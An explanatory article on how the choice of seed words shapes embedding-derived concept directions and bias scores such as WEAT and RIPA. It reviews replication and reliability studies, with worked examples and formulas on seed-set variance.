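# Sensitivity of Embedding-Derived Concept Directions to the Choice of Seed Words

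## Seed words, concept directions and the scores built on them

A concept direction is a vector that stands for an idea, such as gender or pleasantness, inside a space of word vectors. A researcher makes one by choosing a few words for the idea (its seed words), looking up the vector of each word and averaging them. Most ideas that researchers treat this way have two ends, or poles, such as "pleasant" and "unpleasant". Each pole then has its own list, its seed set, and the direction runs from the average of one set to the average of the other. The measurement literature also uses the name "semantic axis" for the same thing. Social scientists use concept directions to measure stereotypes in a body of text, and engineers use them to alter word vectors or to push a language model's output one way or the other. Somebody always has to choose the words first, and another researcher could defend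 a different choice. (A seed word has nothing to do with a random seed, the number that starts a random process.)

### Vectors for words

A word embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of usually 50 to 1,000 numbers learned from text. The method relies on an observation linguists made in the 1950s that words occurring in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. The textbook chapter *Embeddings* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the two best-known methods. Word2vec trains a small classifier to predict whether one word is likely to appear near another, then uses the classifier's weights as the word vectors. GloVe works from ratios of co-occurrence probabilities. Both produce static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, so "mouse" has the same vector whether it means the rodent or the computer device. The individual numbers have no clear meaning, which is one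 reason to look for meaningful directions instead.

The usual way to compare two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(v,w)=\frac{v\cdot w}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}$$

The numerator is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of the vectors' corresponding numbers. The denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. Without it, long vectors would get high scores merely for being long, and frequent words tend to have longer vectors. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. A word's projection on a concept direction is the dot product or the cosine of its vector with that direction.

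A large language model contains vectors of the same kind at its input and output. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's vector in an embedding table. At the output, the unembedding matrix also holds one vector per token, and the model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of that token's vector with the final vector it has computed. *Weight Tying*, a page of notes on models that use one matrix for both jobs, compares the unembedding matrix to a collection of 50,000 templates, where the template best aligned with the final vector marks the most likely next token. A researcher can average seed vectors from either matrix just as from word2vec. In the layers between, the vectors (the model's activations) depend on the surrounding text, so the researcher must also choose a context for each seed word.

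### From seed sets to a direction

Write the vectors of one seed set as $v_1,\dots,v_n$. Their mean is

$$\bar v=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i .$$

The simplest two-ended direction subtracts one such mean from another. An, Kwak and Ahn (2018), in *SemAxis*, built 732 axes this way, starting from pairs of antonyms. With $\bar v^{+}$ and $\bar v^{-}$ for the two pole means, the direction and the score of a word $w$ are

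$$d=\bar v^{+}-\bar v^{-},\qquad \mathrm{score}(w)=\cos(w,d).$$

The two sets can differ in size, and their words need not be paired. Each seed's vector contains a great deal besides the concept, such as topic, register and how common the word is. Subtracting one pole's average from the other's cancels whatever the two averages share equally, but any difference between them stays in $d$, whether or not it has anything to do with the concept.

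Other researchers start from base pairs, which are matched seeds that differ in the concept, such as (she, he). Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman (2022), in *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes*, list this among three families of formula in earlier work. One family averages the pair differences and compares a word with that average, another compares the word with the difference of pole means, as SemAxis does, and the last takes the word's similarity to each pole separately and then subtracts. The first two are closer than they look. If each seed belongs to exactly one pair, then

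$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(x_i-y_i)=\bar x-\bar y ,$$

so the pairing by itself changes nothing, unless the researcher rescales each difference before averaging.

Pairing does matter in the method of Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* They took ten gender pairs, among them she–he, woman–man and Mary–John, and computed the first principal component of the ten differences. That is the unit vector $g$ along which the differences, taken together, are largest:

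$$g=\arg\max_{\lVert u\rVert=1}\ \sum_{i}\bigl(u\cdot(x_i-y_i)\bigr)^2 .$$

The full algorithm subtracts the mean of each pair from both of its word vectors, which leaves half of the difference on either side, and then extracts the leading direction by a standard matrix decomposition. Because the formula squares these half-differences, it determines a line but not which end is female, so the researcher has to orient it afterwards.

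Bolukbasi and colleagues pooled ten word pairs because single pairs are unreliable. Some words have other senses ("man" is also an exclamation and a verb, and "grandfather" is a verb in "to grandfather a regulation"), different pairs carry different stereotypes, and any finite corpus adds noise. The ten difference vectors were therefore not parallel, but one component still explained most of their variance, far more than the leading component of ten random vectors would.

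### One seed replaced

An invented example in two dimensions shows how the list of seed words can determine a result. A word's first coordinate measures pleasantness, and its second measures how closely the word relates to schools and institutions. The arithmetic is the same in real embeddings, though their coordinates don't have such clear meanings.

| Pleasant seeds | Vector | Unpleasant seeds | Vector |
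|---|---|---|---|
| love | (4, 0) | agony | (−3, 0) |
| laughter | (3, −1) | filth | (−3, −1) |
| rainbow | (2, −2) | poison | (−3, −2) |

The pleasant mean is (3, −1) and the unpleasant mean is (−3, −1). Subtracting the unpleasant mean from the pleasant one cancels the second coordinate and gives the direction (6, 0), which measures only pleasantness. The word "exam" has the vector (−1, 4), which makes it slightly unpleasant and strongly related to school. Its dot product with the direction is −6 and its cosine is about −0.24, so "exam" scores as unpleasant.

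If "diploma", at (2, 4), replaces "rainbow", which has the same pleasantness coordinate, the pleasant mean moves to (3, 1). The second coordinates no longer cancel, and the direction becomes (6, 2). The dot product of "exam" with this direction is −6 + 8 = 2, and the cosine is about +0.08. "Exam" now scores as pleasant, although its own vector and the other five seeds have not changed.

In general, replacing a seed $v$ with $v'$ in a set of $n$ shifts the pole mean by $(v'-v)/n$, and shifts the mean's dot product with a word $w$ by $w\cdot(v'-v)/n$. In this example, the second shift is 24/3 = 8. In a set of 25, the same swap would move the score by about 1, too little to turn −6 positive. "Exam" is sensitive to the swap because it lies mostly along the irrelevant coordinate. The score of a word such as "joy", which lies far along the first coordinate, would barely change. The vectors are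 made up, but all seven seeds come from the pleasant and unpleasant lists in the best-known test of this kind.

### WEAT and RIPA

That test is the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, introduced in 2017. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words into paired categories. WEAT has two sets of target words, $T_1$ and $T_2$ (flowers and insects, say), and two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$ (pleasant and unpleasant). The score of one word is

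$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b).$$

The WEAT score subtracts last, but it is still a projection. A cosine is a dot product of unit-length vectors, so $s(w,A,B)$ equals the dot product of the unit-length $w$ with the difference between the means of the unit-length attribute vectors. If the seeds already have length 1, WEAT and SemAxis rank words identically. In the example above, where the seeds have other lengths, the WEAT score of "exam" goes from about −0.49 to +0.05 when "diploma" replaces "rainbow", so changing the formula does not remove the sensitivity to seed choice.

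The test statistic adds up the word scores over the targets:

$$s(T_1,T_2,A,B)=\sum_{x\in T_1}s(x,A,B)-\sum_{y\in T_2}s(y,A,B).$$

The effect size puts the same contrast on a standard scale:

$$\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in T_1}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in T_2}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std\text{-}dev}_{w\in T_1\cup T_2}\,s(w,A,B)}.$$

The WEAT effect size has a maximum of 2, which it reaches when all the words within each target set have the same score and the two sets' scores differ. Caliskan and colleagues obtained 1.50 for flowers against insects, with 25 words in each of the four lists. The original experiment with 32 people gave 1.35, but Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures because the "subjects" of a WEAT are words.

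For significance they used a permutation test. Pool the target words, split them again into two sets of equal size in every possible way, and count how often a split gives a larger statistic than the real one:

$$p=\Pr_i\bigl[s(T_{1i},T_{2i},A,B)>s(T_1,T_2,A,B)\bigr].$$

Fifty target words can be split into two equal sets in about 126 trillion ways. According to the supplement to *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, Caliskan and colleagues sampled 100,000 of these splits and fitted a normal distribution. Their text describes permuting the attribute words, but their formula permutes only the target words and keeps the attribute sets $A$ and $B$ fixed. A tiny p-value therefore doesn't show how the result would change with a different list of pleasant words.

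*Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021) proves that WEAT can show no bias even when associations exist. The effect size is zero if each target set has one word with a high score and one with a low score, and the scores match across the sets. If all the target words have the same score, the denominator is zero and the effect size is undefined.

All four lists in a WEAT are seed sets in the sense used here, because a researcher chose each of them to stand for a concept. The numerator of the effect size makes this plain. With every vector scaled to length 1, it equals

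$$(\bar t_1-\bar t_2)\cdot(\bar a-\bar b),$$

the dot product of two concept directions, one for each contrast. An odd choice of flowers can tilt it as surely as an odd choice of pleasant words. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, the draft of the same work, explain that they used baskets of words because single words have several meanings and give noisy comparisons. They took the baskets from the psychological studies they were replicating and never invented their own. That protects against picking words to suit the answer, though it cannot make the words right for the corpus.

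Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, offered a replacement, the relational inner product association or RIPA. For one base pair $(x,y)$ it is

$$\beta(w;b)=w\cdot b,\qquad b=\frac{x-y}{\lVert x-y\rVert}.$$

With several word pairs, $b$ is the first principal component of their differences, as in Bolukbasi and colleagues' method. RIPA scales $b$ to length 1 but does not normalise the word vector, because in embeddings such as word2vec its length contains information about the corpus. Under idealised conditions, the word2vec score is proportional to $\log\frac{p(w\mid x)}{p(w\mid y)}$, where $p(w\mid x)$ is the probability of $w$ occurring near $x$.

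Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that RIPA is robust to the choice of pair, so replacing (man, woman) with (king, queen) should make a negligible difference. The argument holds if the pairs have roughly the same difference vector. This is a strong assumption, because Bolukbasi and colleagues had found that gender pairs are not parallel in practice. For a concept such as pleasantness, it is not even obvious which words to pair.

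### Reading and writing

Researchers use a concept direction in two ways. The first, reading, is scoring something with the direction while leaving the model unchanged. All the scores above are readings of word vectors, and the same formulas work on a language model's activations. For instance, *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024) fed single words through the language model BERT, took each word's vector at every hidden layer, ran a WEAT on each layer and averaged the effect sizes.

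Writing means changing vectors with the direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues did both with the same $g$. They read 327 occupation words with it and found an average absolute cosine of 0.08. Then they removed the component along $g$ from words that ought to be gender-neutral and rescaled what was left:

$$w\ \leftarrow\ \frac{w-(w\cdot g)\,g}{\lVert w-(w\cdot g)\,g\rVert}.$$

Engineers usually write a concept direction into a language model by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the model's activations while it runs.

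A flaw in the seeds affects reading and writing differently. If "diploma" tilts the pleasantness direction towards schools, the scores go wrong mainly for words related to schools, and a researcher who looks at them may notice. In writing, the engineer adds the school component along with the pleasantness to every activation that the intervention modifies, whatever the text is about. Seeds that change only the length of the direction also change the steering but not the cosine scores, because a cosine is the same for $d$ and $2d$, whereas adding $2d$ to an activation shifts it twice as far as adding $d$.

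### The concept and the list

How much of a result, then, belongs to the concept, and how much to the list of words that stood in for it? It helps to split each seed's vector into parts. Suppose seed $i$ of a pole is

$$v_i=m+c+u+\varepsilon_i ,$$

where $m$ is what the seeds of both poles have in common, $c$ is the pole's share of the concept, $u$ is anything else that the seeds of this pole have in common, and $\varepsilon_i$ is peculiar to the one word. Subtracting the pole means gives

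$$d=(c^{+}-c^{-})+(u^{+}-u^{-})+(\bar\varepsilon^{+}-\bar\varepsilon^{-}).$$

Only the first bracket represents the concept. The last bracket shrinks as the seed sets grow, provided the words' quirks are independent of each other. It is a source of seed-set variance, which is the spread of a result across different defensible seed lists. The middle bracket is shared seed error. If every pleasant seed came from graduation speeches, adding fifty more from the same speeches would not change this error. Two researchers who both used such speeches would agree closely and both be wrong. Their measurement would be reliable, because repeating it gives the same answer, but not valid, because it measures something other than pleasantness.

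The researcher sees only the sum of the three bracketed terms, so no formula in this section separates them. The obvious first check is to compare results across seed lists. *Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) surveyed the seed sets behind published bias measurements and found that researchers rarely do this. Caliskan and colleagues did so once, in passing, when they tested one set of names against two pleasant–unpleasant lists and got effect sizes of 1.50 and 1.28.

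## How far results move when the seed words change

Antoniak and Mimno then made the comparison they had found missing elsewhere. They imagined a scholar who wants to know whether book reviewers portray women more negatively in one genre than in another, and who could use any of several published lists of words for women. Antoniak and Mimno took six such lists from five papers and trained word2vec on two collections of reviews from the website Goodreads, 197,000 of romance novels and 136,000 of history and biography. They retrained on 20 random resamples of each collection to see how much the results depended on which reviews it happened to include. Then they measured the cosine similarity between each list and an averaged vector for unpleasantness.

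The six lists gave similar answers for the romance reviews but widely varying ones for the history and biography reviews. With some lists the two genres showed no significant difference, and with others the gap was much larger, so the scholar's conclusion would depend on which list she had copied. Similar variation appeared in a ready-made model that Google had trained on 100 billion words of news, so small corpora are not the whole explanation.

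The six lists do not represent "women" equally well. One includes "woman", "women", "she" and "her". Another includes "coquette", "nun", "widow" and "witch", and a third consists of jobs that people stereotype as female, such as "nanny", "receptionist" and "socialite". The job list represents a different concept, so its disagreement with the first list is not really seed-set variance, which is the variation among defensible lists for the same concept. The test also has only one pole. Subtracting a matching list for men would have cancelled some of what the vocabulary of history books contributes to any list of people. Comparing the more conventional lists, each with its male counterpart subtracted, would probably show a narrower spread.

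A year later van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, repeated the work. The original code was not public, so they rewrote all of it from the published description and from emails with Antoniak. The similarity to unpleasantness again varied greatly from list to list. Some details differ from the original:

- They could not match the vocabulary sizes. Their Wikipedia corpus had 228,318 distinct words, against 546,828 in the original.
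- They found the original inconsistent about how rare a word could be before the model dropped it, and tried minimum counts of 0, 10 and 100.
- Their text describes comparing the lists with the word "unpleasantness", where the original cites the WEAT for its averaged vector.
- In Wikipedia and newspaper text they confirmed that a direction explains less of the variation between paired seeds when the two seed sets lie close together. In the Goodreads reviews this trend was almost absent or slightly reversed.

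The replication used the same lists and corpora, so it shows that the result does not depend on one team's code, but it adds no evidence about other concepts.

In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) surveyed and tested bias metrics for language models such as BERT. They found that many of the metrics were incompatible with one another and depended heavily on the seed words, the template sentences around them and the method of extracting a vector. They advise against metrics based on embeddings and recommend testing fairness in the tasks that a model performs.

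### One base pair exchanged for another

The most detailed figures come from Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*. They used each of the ten gender pairs of Bolukbasi and colleagues alone to score 320 professions in the Google News embedding, and checked how often the pairs agreed on whether a profession leans female or male. They did this with the WEAT word score, RIPA, and a third measure based on the 100 gender-neutral words nearest to a given word, which subtracts the share of those neighbours that lean male from the share that lean female.

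For agreement they used Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that discounts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}.$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Measure | Kappa across the ten pairs | Pair changes that moved a score by at least one standard deviation | Professions with the same direction for every pair |
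|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT word score | 0.45 | 69% | about a quarter |
| RIPA | 0.42 | 66% | about a quarter |
| Neighbour measure | 0.29 | 71% | under 15% |

If each pair classes half of the professions as male and half as female, chance agreement is 50%. A kappa of 0.45 then means that two pairs agree on a little over 72% of professions, and a kappa of 0.29 means about 65%. The RIPA score of "surgeon", for example, is male with (she, he) but female with (woman, man). Capitalising both words of a pair also reversed many directions.

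A score near zero can change sign after only a small shift, so the magnitude column matters too. Zhang and colleagues scored 48,088 common words with all ten pairs and measured shifts against the standard deviation of those scores. About two-thirds of pair changes moved a profession's score by at least one standard deviation. Two unrelated scores from a normal distribution with that standard deviation would differ by that much only about 48% of the time, so professions' scores presumably vary more than those of ordinary words, which makes one standard deviation a fairly low bar for them.

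All ten pairs put one profession in four on the same side, compared with about one in 500 if each pair had assigned sides at random. The average cosine between the difference vectors of two pairs was 0.5, while for randomly chosen words it was 0.00, with a standard deviation of 0.09. But a cosine of 0.5 is still an angle of 60 degrees. If word vectors pointed equally often in every direction, two directions separated by an angle $\theta$ would give a word opposite signs with probability $\theta/180°$, which is one word in three at 60 degrees. Real word vectors are not so evenly scattered, but the estimate is not far from the disagreement of roughly 28% implied by a kappa of 0.45.

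Ethayarajh and colleagues claimed that RIPA would hardly change if (king, queen) replaced (man, woman). When Zhang and colleagues made that replacement, the direction of the measured bias changed for 91 of the 320 professions, or 28%. The difference vectors of the two pairs are evidently less alike than Ethayarajh and colleagues assumed.

Changing the seed pair affected results more than changing the formula, at least between the two measures that use dot products, RIPA and the WEAT word score. With the pair held fixed, these two measures agreed on the direction of professions with an average kappa of 0.83. Different pairs agreed less, with a kappa of 0.45 under the WEAT word score and 0.42 under RIPA. The neighbour measure agreed with either of the other two at about 0.48 when the pair was fixed, only slightly above the agreement between different pairs.

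Nobody knows the true gender lean of "surgeon" in a news corpus, so these results can't show which pair is right. Zhang and colleagues therefore also scored two lists of words with known answers. One had 26 animal names, such as "hen" and "rooster". The other had 58 words based on the Bem Sex Role Inventory, a 1974 questionnaire about traits that people considered desirable in men or in women. With the WEAT word score, (mother, father) agreed most with the expected answers on the traits, at a kappa of 0.45, and (girl, boy) agreed least, at −0.08. On the animals, (girl, boy) was among the best pairs, at 0.54, and (mother, father) was among the worst, at 0.23.

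### One word in each set

Ethayarajh and colleagues pushed the WEAT to its smallest possible size and proved that, with one word in each of its four sets, the effect size is always 2 or −2. Those are its extreme values, and the test reaches them whatever the words are. The proof takes a few lines. Let $T_1$ contain only $w_1$ and $T_2$ only $w_2$, and write $s_1$ and $s_2$ for their scores. The numerator of the effect size is $s_1-s_2$. The denominator is the standard deviation of two numbers, each of which lies $|s_1-s_2|/2$ from their mean, and therefore

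$$\text{effect size}=\frac{s_1-s_2}{|s_1-s_2|/2}=\pm 2 .$$

The size of the difference cancels and only its sign remains. The number of attribute words doesn't matter, so the same thing happens with one target word on each side and 25 attribute words at each pole. Some researchers compute the denominator as a sample standard deviation, as *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) does. The result is then always about 1.41 or −1.41, which still gives only the sign of the difference.

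The sign, meanwhile, depends on the attribute words. Comparing "door" with "curtain" gave these results:

| $A$ | $B$ | Test statistic | Effect size | p-value | "Door" leans, relative to "curtain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| masculine | feminine | 0.021 | 2.0 | 0.0 | male |
| girlish | boyish | −0.042 | −2.0 | 0.5 | male, but "inconclusive" by the test |
| woman | man | 0.071 | 2.0 | 0.0 | female |

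"Dog" and "cat" with the attributes "womanly" and "manly" had a test statistic of just 0.001, and the effect size was again 2.0.

The p-values are almost meaningless because two target words give the permutation test only two splits to compare, the real one and the one with the words exchanged. Exchanging the words reverses the sign of the statistic. The test therefore gives $p=0$ if the real statistic is positive, because neither split exceeds it, and $p=1/2$ if it is negative, because the exchanged split does. Two identical scores also give $p=0$, so no other value is possible. A pair of words with no real association would reach $p=0$ half the time. The "inconclusive" row is an artefact of the same rule. If "boyish" is listed first and "girlish" second, the statistic becomes 0.042, the effect size 2.0 and the p-value 0.

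Nobody runs a serious WEAT with single words, so how far does the warning extend? The spread of the effect size under random splitting has an exact formula. For $n$ words in each target set, random splits give effect sizes with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{2n-1}} .$$

The standard deviation of the effect size expected by chance is 2 for one word per set, about 0.52 for eight and about 0.29 for 25. Caliskan and colleagues found an effect size of 1.50 for flowers and insects with 25 words per set, which is more than five standard deviations from zero, so the single-word result does not undermine it. An effect size of 0.5 with eight words per set is within the range of chance. These figures apply only to the target words, but "door" changed from male to female because of the attribute words.

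Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, are more pessimistic about lists of ordinary length. They object that the WEAT and similar metrics average each word's similarities and then treat the averages as raw data, which hides how much the individual similarities vary. When they simulated data without the bias in question, the usual methods could easily produce results similar to the published ones. They instead use a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates the association at several levels and keeps the uncertainty at each. With the original religion, gender and race lists, its intervals were fairly wide, and the differences between stereotyped and neutral words were not very large.

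### Why many pairs can agree when single pairs do not

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (Du, Fang and Nguyen, 2021). The researchers collected 23 gender pairs from earlier work and trained embeddings on Wikipedia articles and on two Reddit forums, one about science and one about history. They used two training algorithms for each corpus and averaged the scores from 32 training runs to remove the effect of random starting points. They then tested whether the 23 pairs as a group scored words consistently.

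Their statistic was Cronbach's alpha, which psychologists use to check whether the questions in a questionnaire hang together. Here each base pair plays the part of a question and each target word the part of a respondent. For $k$ pairs,

$$\alpha=\frac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the scores that pair $i$ gives to the target words, and $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of the words' total scores over all pairs. If the pairs rise and fall together, the total varies much more than the separate variances would suggest, and alpha approaches 1. A common rule of thumb accepts 0.7 or more. The ensemble of base pairs generally met that standard, and Du and colleagues concluded that a word's bias score is generally consistent across gender pairs.

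That seems to contradict the professions that changed sign, and Du and colleagues cite that earlier result as a reason for their own study. The two findings fit together once one notices how alpha depends on the number of pairs. If all the pairs have the same variance and the average correlation between two of them is $\bar r$, the formula becomes

$$\alpha=\frac{k\,\bar r}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}.$$

This version is the standardised alpha. Setting it to 0.7 with $k=23$ gives $\bar r=0.7/7.6\approx 0.09$, so 23 pairs would pass the 0.7 threshold with an average correlation of only about 0.09, which is close to no relationship.

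The next table extends the calculation. Its second column gives the chance that two single pairs put a word on the same side, $\tfrac12+\arcsin(\bar r)/\pi$, assuming scores are normally distributed around zero.

| Average correlation between two pairs | Same direction from two single pairs | Alpha for 10 pairs | Alpha for 23 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 53% | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.30 | 60% | 0.81 | 0.91 |
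| 0.50 | 67% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 0.65 | 73% | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The kappas for the professions correspond to average correlations of very roughly 0.44 to 0.65, which the formula converts to an alpha of about 0.9 for ten pairs. The pairs that disagreed about "surgeon" would therefore probably pass the reliability test easily if a researcher averaged them. Alpha measures the reliability of the average over the whole set, whereas kappa measures how well the results from one pair agree with those from another.

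Alpha also does not detect a constant shift in scores between seed pairs. Suppose one pair gives every profession a score 0.05 higher than another pair does. The two pairs rank the professions identically, their scores have a correlation of 1 and alpha is no lower, but every profession between −0.05 and 0 on the lower scale changes from male to female. This shift matters to anyone who reports that a profession is "female-biased" rather than only its rank.

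Eight of the 23 pairs are plurals of other pairs in the list, such as (boys, girls) and (boy, girl), which leaves 15 that differ in more than grammatical number. Near-duplicates correlate strongly, so they raise alpha without adding much information. With 15 pairs, an alpha of 0.7 would need an average correlation of about 0.13, which is still low, so the duplicates weaken the result but don't overturn it.

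Du and colleagues applied the same statistic to six target lists from the WEAT, each with eight words. Most lists were acceptably consistent, but not in every corpus. The mathematics list was highly consistent on the science forum, but on the history forum its alpha was low and varied greatly with the algorithm and scoring formula. A list's consistency can depend on the corpus, as it did for the female lists, which were consistent in romance but not in history. The three scoring formulas, the same ones used in the study of professions, also agreed poorly with one another overall.

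Cronbach's alpha cannot detect an error that all the seed pairs share. If all 23 pairs lean towards family life because so many of them are words for relatives, that lean raises the correlations between the pairs' scores, and therefore alpha. Du and colleagues say that they did not study validity.

Researchers who average seeds often assume that the seeds are interchangeable, and Deng and Li (2026) state this assumption explicitly in *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text*. They score the posts of 177,829 users of a Chinese fitness app on axes such as goal commitment, with words like "persist" at one end and "quit" at the other. They argue that adding or removing a few words changes how reliable the measurement is, but not the concept being measured. The averages over 23 pairs support this as long as the new words resemble the old ones. The trait and animal tests are evidence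 against it for single pairs, because replacing (mother, father) with (girl, boy) changed which kind of gendered word the direction could be used to recognise. Deng and Li also checked that their axes were stable over time, but such a check keeps the seed words fixed, so it does not test the effect of changing them.

### Longer lists

If averages over many seeds are steadier, longer lists might change the conclusions of the original WEAT. Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2018) tested this with GloVe vectors in *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data*. They kept the target words but replaced the short attribute lists with the closest categories from LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a set of much longer word lists that psychologists use to analyse text. For example, they replaced the "career" list with the LIWC category for work.

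The conclusions held. European-American names were closer to positive emotion than African-American names were, science and mathematics were closer to male words than the arts were, and male names were closer to work and female names to family. The second pleasant–unpleasant list that Caliskan and colleagues tried also did not change the direction of their result. For these contrasts, at least, the direction of the result does not depend on one choice of attribute words.

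When Sutton and colleagues replaced the original target lists of male and female names with a much larger set from an online list of baby names, the gap between the sexes on work and family shrank to minor differences. The original names had also made men look slightly more positive than women, but with the larger set there was no clear difference. The short lists may have happened to contain unusually stereotyped names. But a long list of baby names also includes uncommon ones, whose vectors are based on few occurrences, and noise in those vectors could have obscured a real difference.

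## Number, closeness and pairing of seeds

Averaging more seeds removes the peculiarities of individual words. The number of seeds needed depends on how far apart the two poles are and how widely the seeds scatter around them.

### The arithmetic of a seed average

Write $\mu$ for $m+c$ in the earlier formula for a seed's vector, so that

$$v_i=\mu+u+\varepsilon_i .$$

As before, $u$ is the shared seed error and $\varepsilon_i$ is the deviation peculiar to the one word. The average of $n$ seeds is then

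$$\bar v=\mu+u+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i .$$

Let $t$ be the total variance of the seeds within a pole, meaning the average squared length of $\varepsilon_i$. If the deviations are independent, their dot products with one another average to zero and only the squared lengths remain:

$$E\left\lVert\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\varepsilon_i\right\rVert^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\cdot n\,t=\frac{t}{n}.$$

Using ten times as many seeds reduces this variance to a tenth but leaves $u$ (for instance, the effect of using only rare words for one pole) unchanged.

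Now suppose that two researchers independently draw $n$ seeds per pole from the same two large pools of suitable words. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the means of the two pools, including any shared error, and let $D$ be its squared length. The two directions are $d=\Delta+e$ and $d'=\Delta+e'$, where $e$ and $e'$ are what remains of the individual deviations. Both poles contribute to each remainder, so its expected squared length is $2t/n$. The remainders are independent of each other, so the dot product of $d$ and $d'$ averages $D$, while the squared length of each averages $D+2t/n$. Dividing one by the other gives

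$$\cos(d,d')\approx\frac{D}{D+2t/n}.$$

The numbers in the next table are hypothetical and assume $D=0.2$ and $t=0.8$. With vectors of length 1, these values arise when the average cosine is 0.2 between two seeds from the same pole and 0.1 between two seeds from opposite poles.

| Seeds per pole | Cosine between two independent directions | Cosine of one direction with $\Delta$ | Cosine between two directions from differently flawed pools |
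|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 25 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| 200 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.72 |

Two equally careful researchers would get directions about 67 degrees apart with five seeds per pole, and about 31 degrees apart with 50. Each direction is closer to $\Delta$ than to the other direction, because $\Delta$ is not noisy. Its cosine with $\Delta$ is roughly the square root of the cosine between the two directions.

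The last column adds an error shared by all the seeds from one source. It assumes that the concept accounts for 0.15 of the 0.2 and that the shared error, which is at right angles to the concept, accounts for the other 0.05. The second researcher uses a different source, with an equally large but unrelated error. The cosine between the two researchers' directions therefore can't exceed 0.15/0.2, or 0.75, however many words they add. If both had used the same source, the cosine would have approached 1 as they added words.

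The formula rests on several assumptions:

- The seeds are independent draws. Near-synonyms such as "rich" and "affluent" share some of their quirks, so ten of them do the work of fewer than ten independent words. Published lists also borrow from one another, which makes their directions more alike than the formula predicts.
- Seeds scatter equally widely in both poles, and both sets have the same size.
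- The deviations are spread over many dimensions. If a few dimensions contain most of the variance, the cosine for any particular pair of lists can be far from the average.

Without the second assumption, the sets can differ in size, and $2t/n$ becomes $t/n^{+}+t/n^{-}$, where the smaller set contributes the larger term. In the illustration, 50 seeds at one pole and five at the other give a cosine of 0.53, slightly worse than ten at each.

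Fewer seeds also make the direction longer. Its expected squared length is $D+2t/n$, so a direction from five seeds per pole is about 1.5 times as long as one from 50. The extra length comes entirely from noise, and it affects steering but not cosine scores.

Writing $r$ for the cosine at $n=1$, which is $D/(D+2t)$, turns the formula into

$$\cos(d,d')\approx\frac{n\,r}{1+(n-1)\,r},$$

which is the standardised alpha again. The number of seeds needed therefore depends on how alike the directions from single seeds or pairs are. For gender pairs Zhang and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.5, so ten pairs should give a cosine of about 0.91. The illustration has $r=0.11$, and needs about 80 seeds per pole to do as well.

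Experiments with a related method support the $1/n$ rule. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) studied directions that separate a neural network's activations on examples of a concept from its activations on random examples. They proved that the variance of such a direction falls as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples. When the direction is a plain difference of means, its variance equals the total variance of the random examples divided by $N$. In tests on image, tabular, text and combined image-text data, with $N$ between 10 and 300, the variance fell at roughly that rate. But they redrew only the random examples and kept the concept examples fixed, so the tests confirm the $1/N$ scaling but don't measure how much the choice of seed words matters.

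A standard score for these directions depends only on a sign. It is the share of inputs for which moving along the direction raises the model's score for a given class. The variance of this share, however, often stopped falling as $N$ grew. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to borderline inputs, whose sign can flip after a tiny change in the direction. The same would apply to a count of "female-leaning" professions, because a profession whose true score is exactly zero would fall on either side of zero at random with any number of seeds.

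### Gains from longer lists

In *The Geometry of Culture*, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2019) asked 398 people in the United States to rate 59 words, such as "steak", "golf" and "banker", on scales for class, gender and race, and compared the ratings with projections in an embedding trained on books from 2000 to 2012. For class, they collected 42 pairs of words meaning rich and poor from five thesauri and built directions from random selections of 1 to 42 pairs, with 400 selections for each number.

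A direction from a single pair had an average correlation of about 0.2 with the ratings. The correlation rose with more pairs, but by less each time, reaching 0.53 with all 42. Antoniak and Mimno summarise the result as small increases from more pairs. This is accurate for a researcher who already has ten pairs, since Kozlowski and colleagues report that results from 10 and 40 pairs did not differ substantially, but the increase is large for a researcher who has only one.

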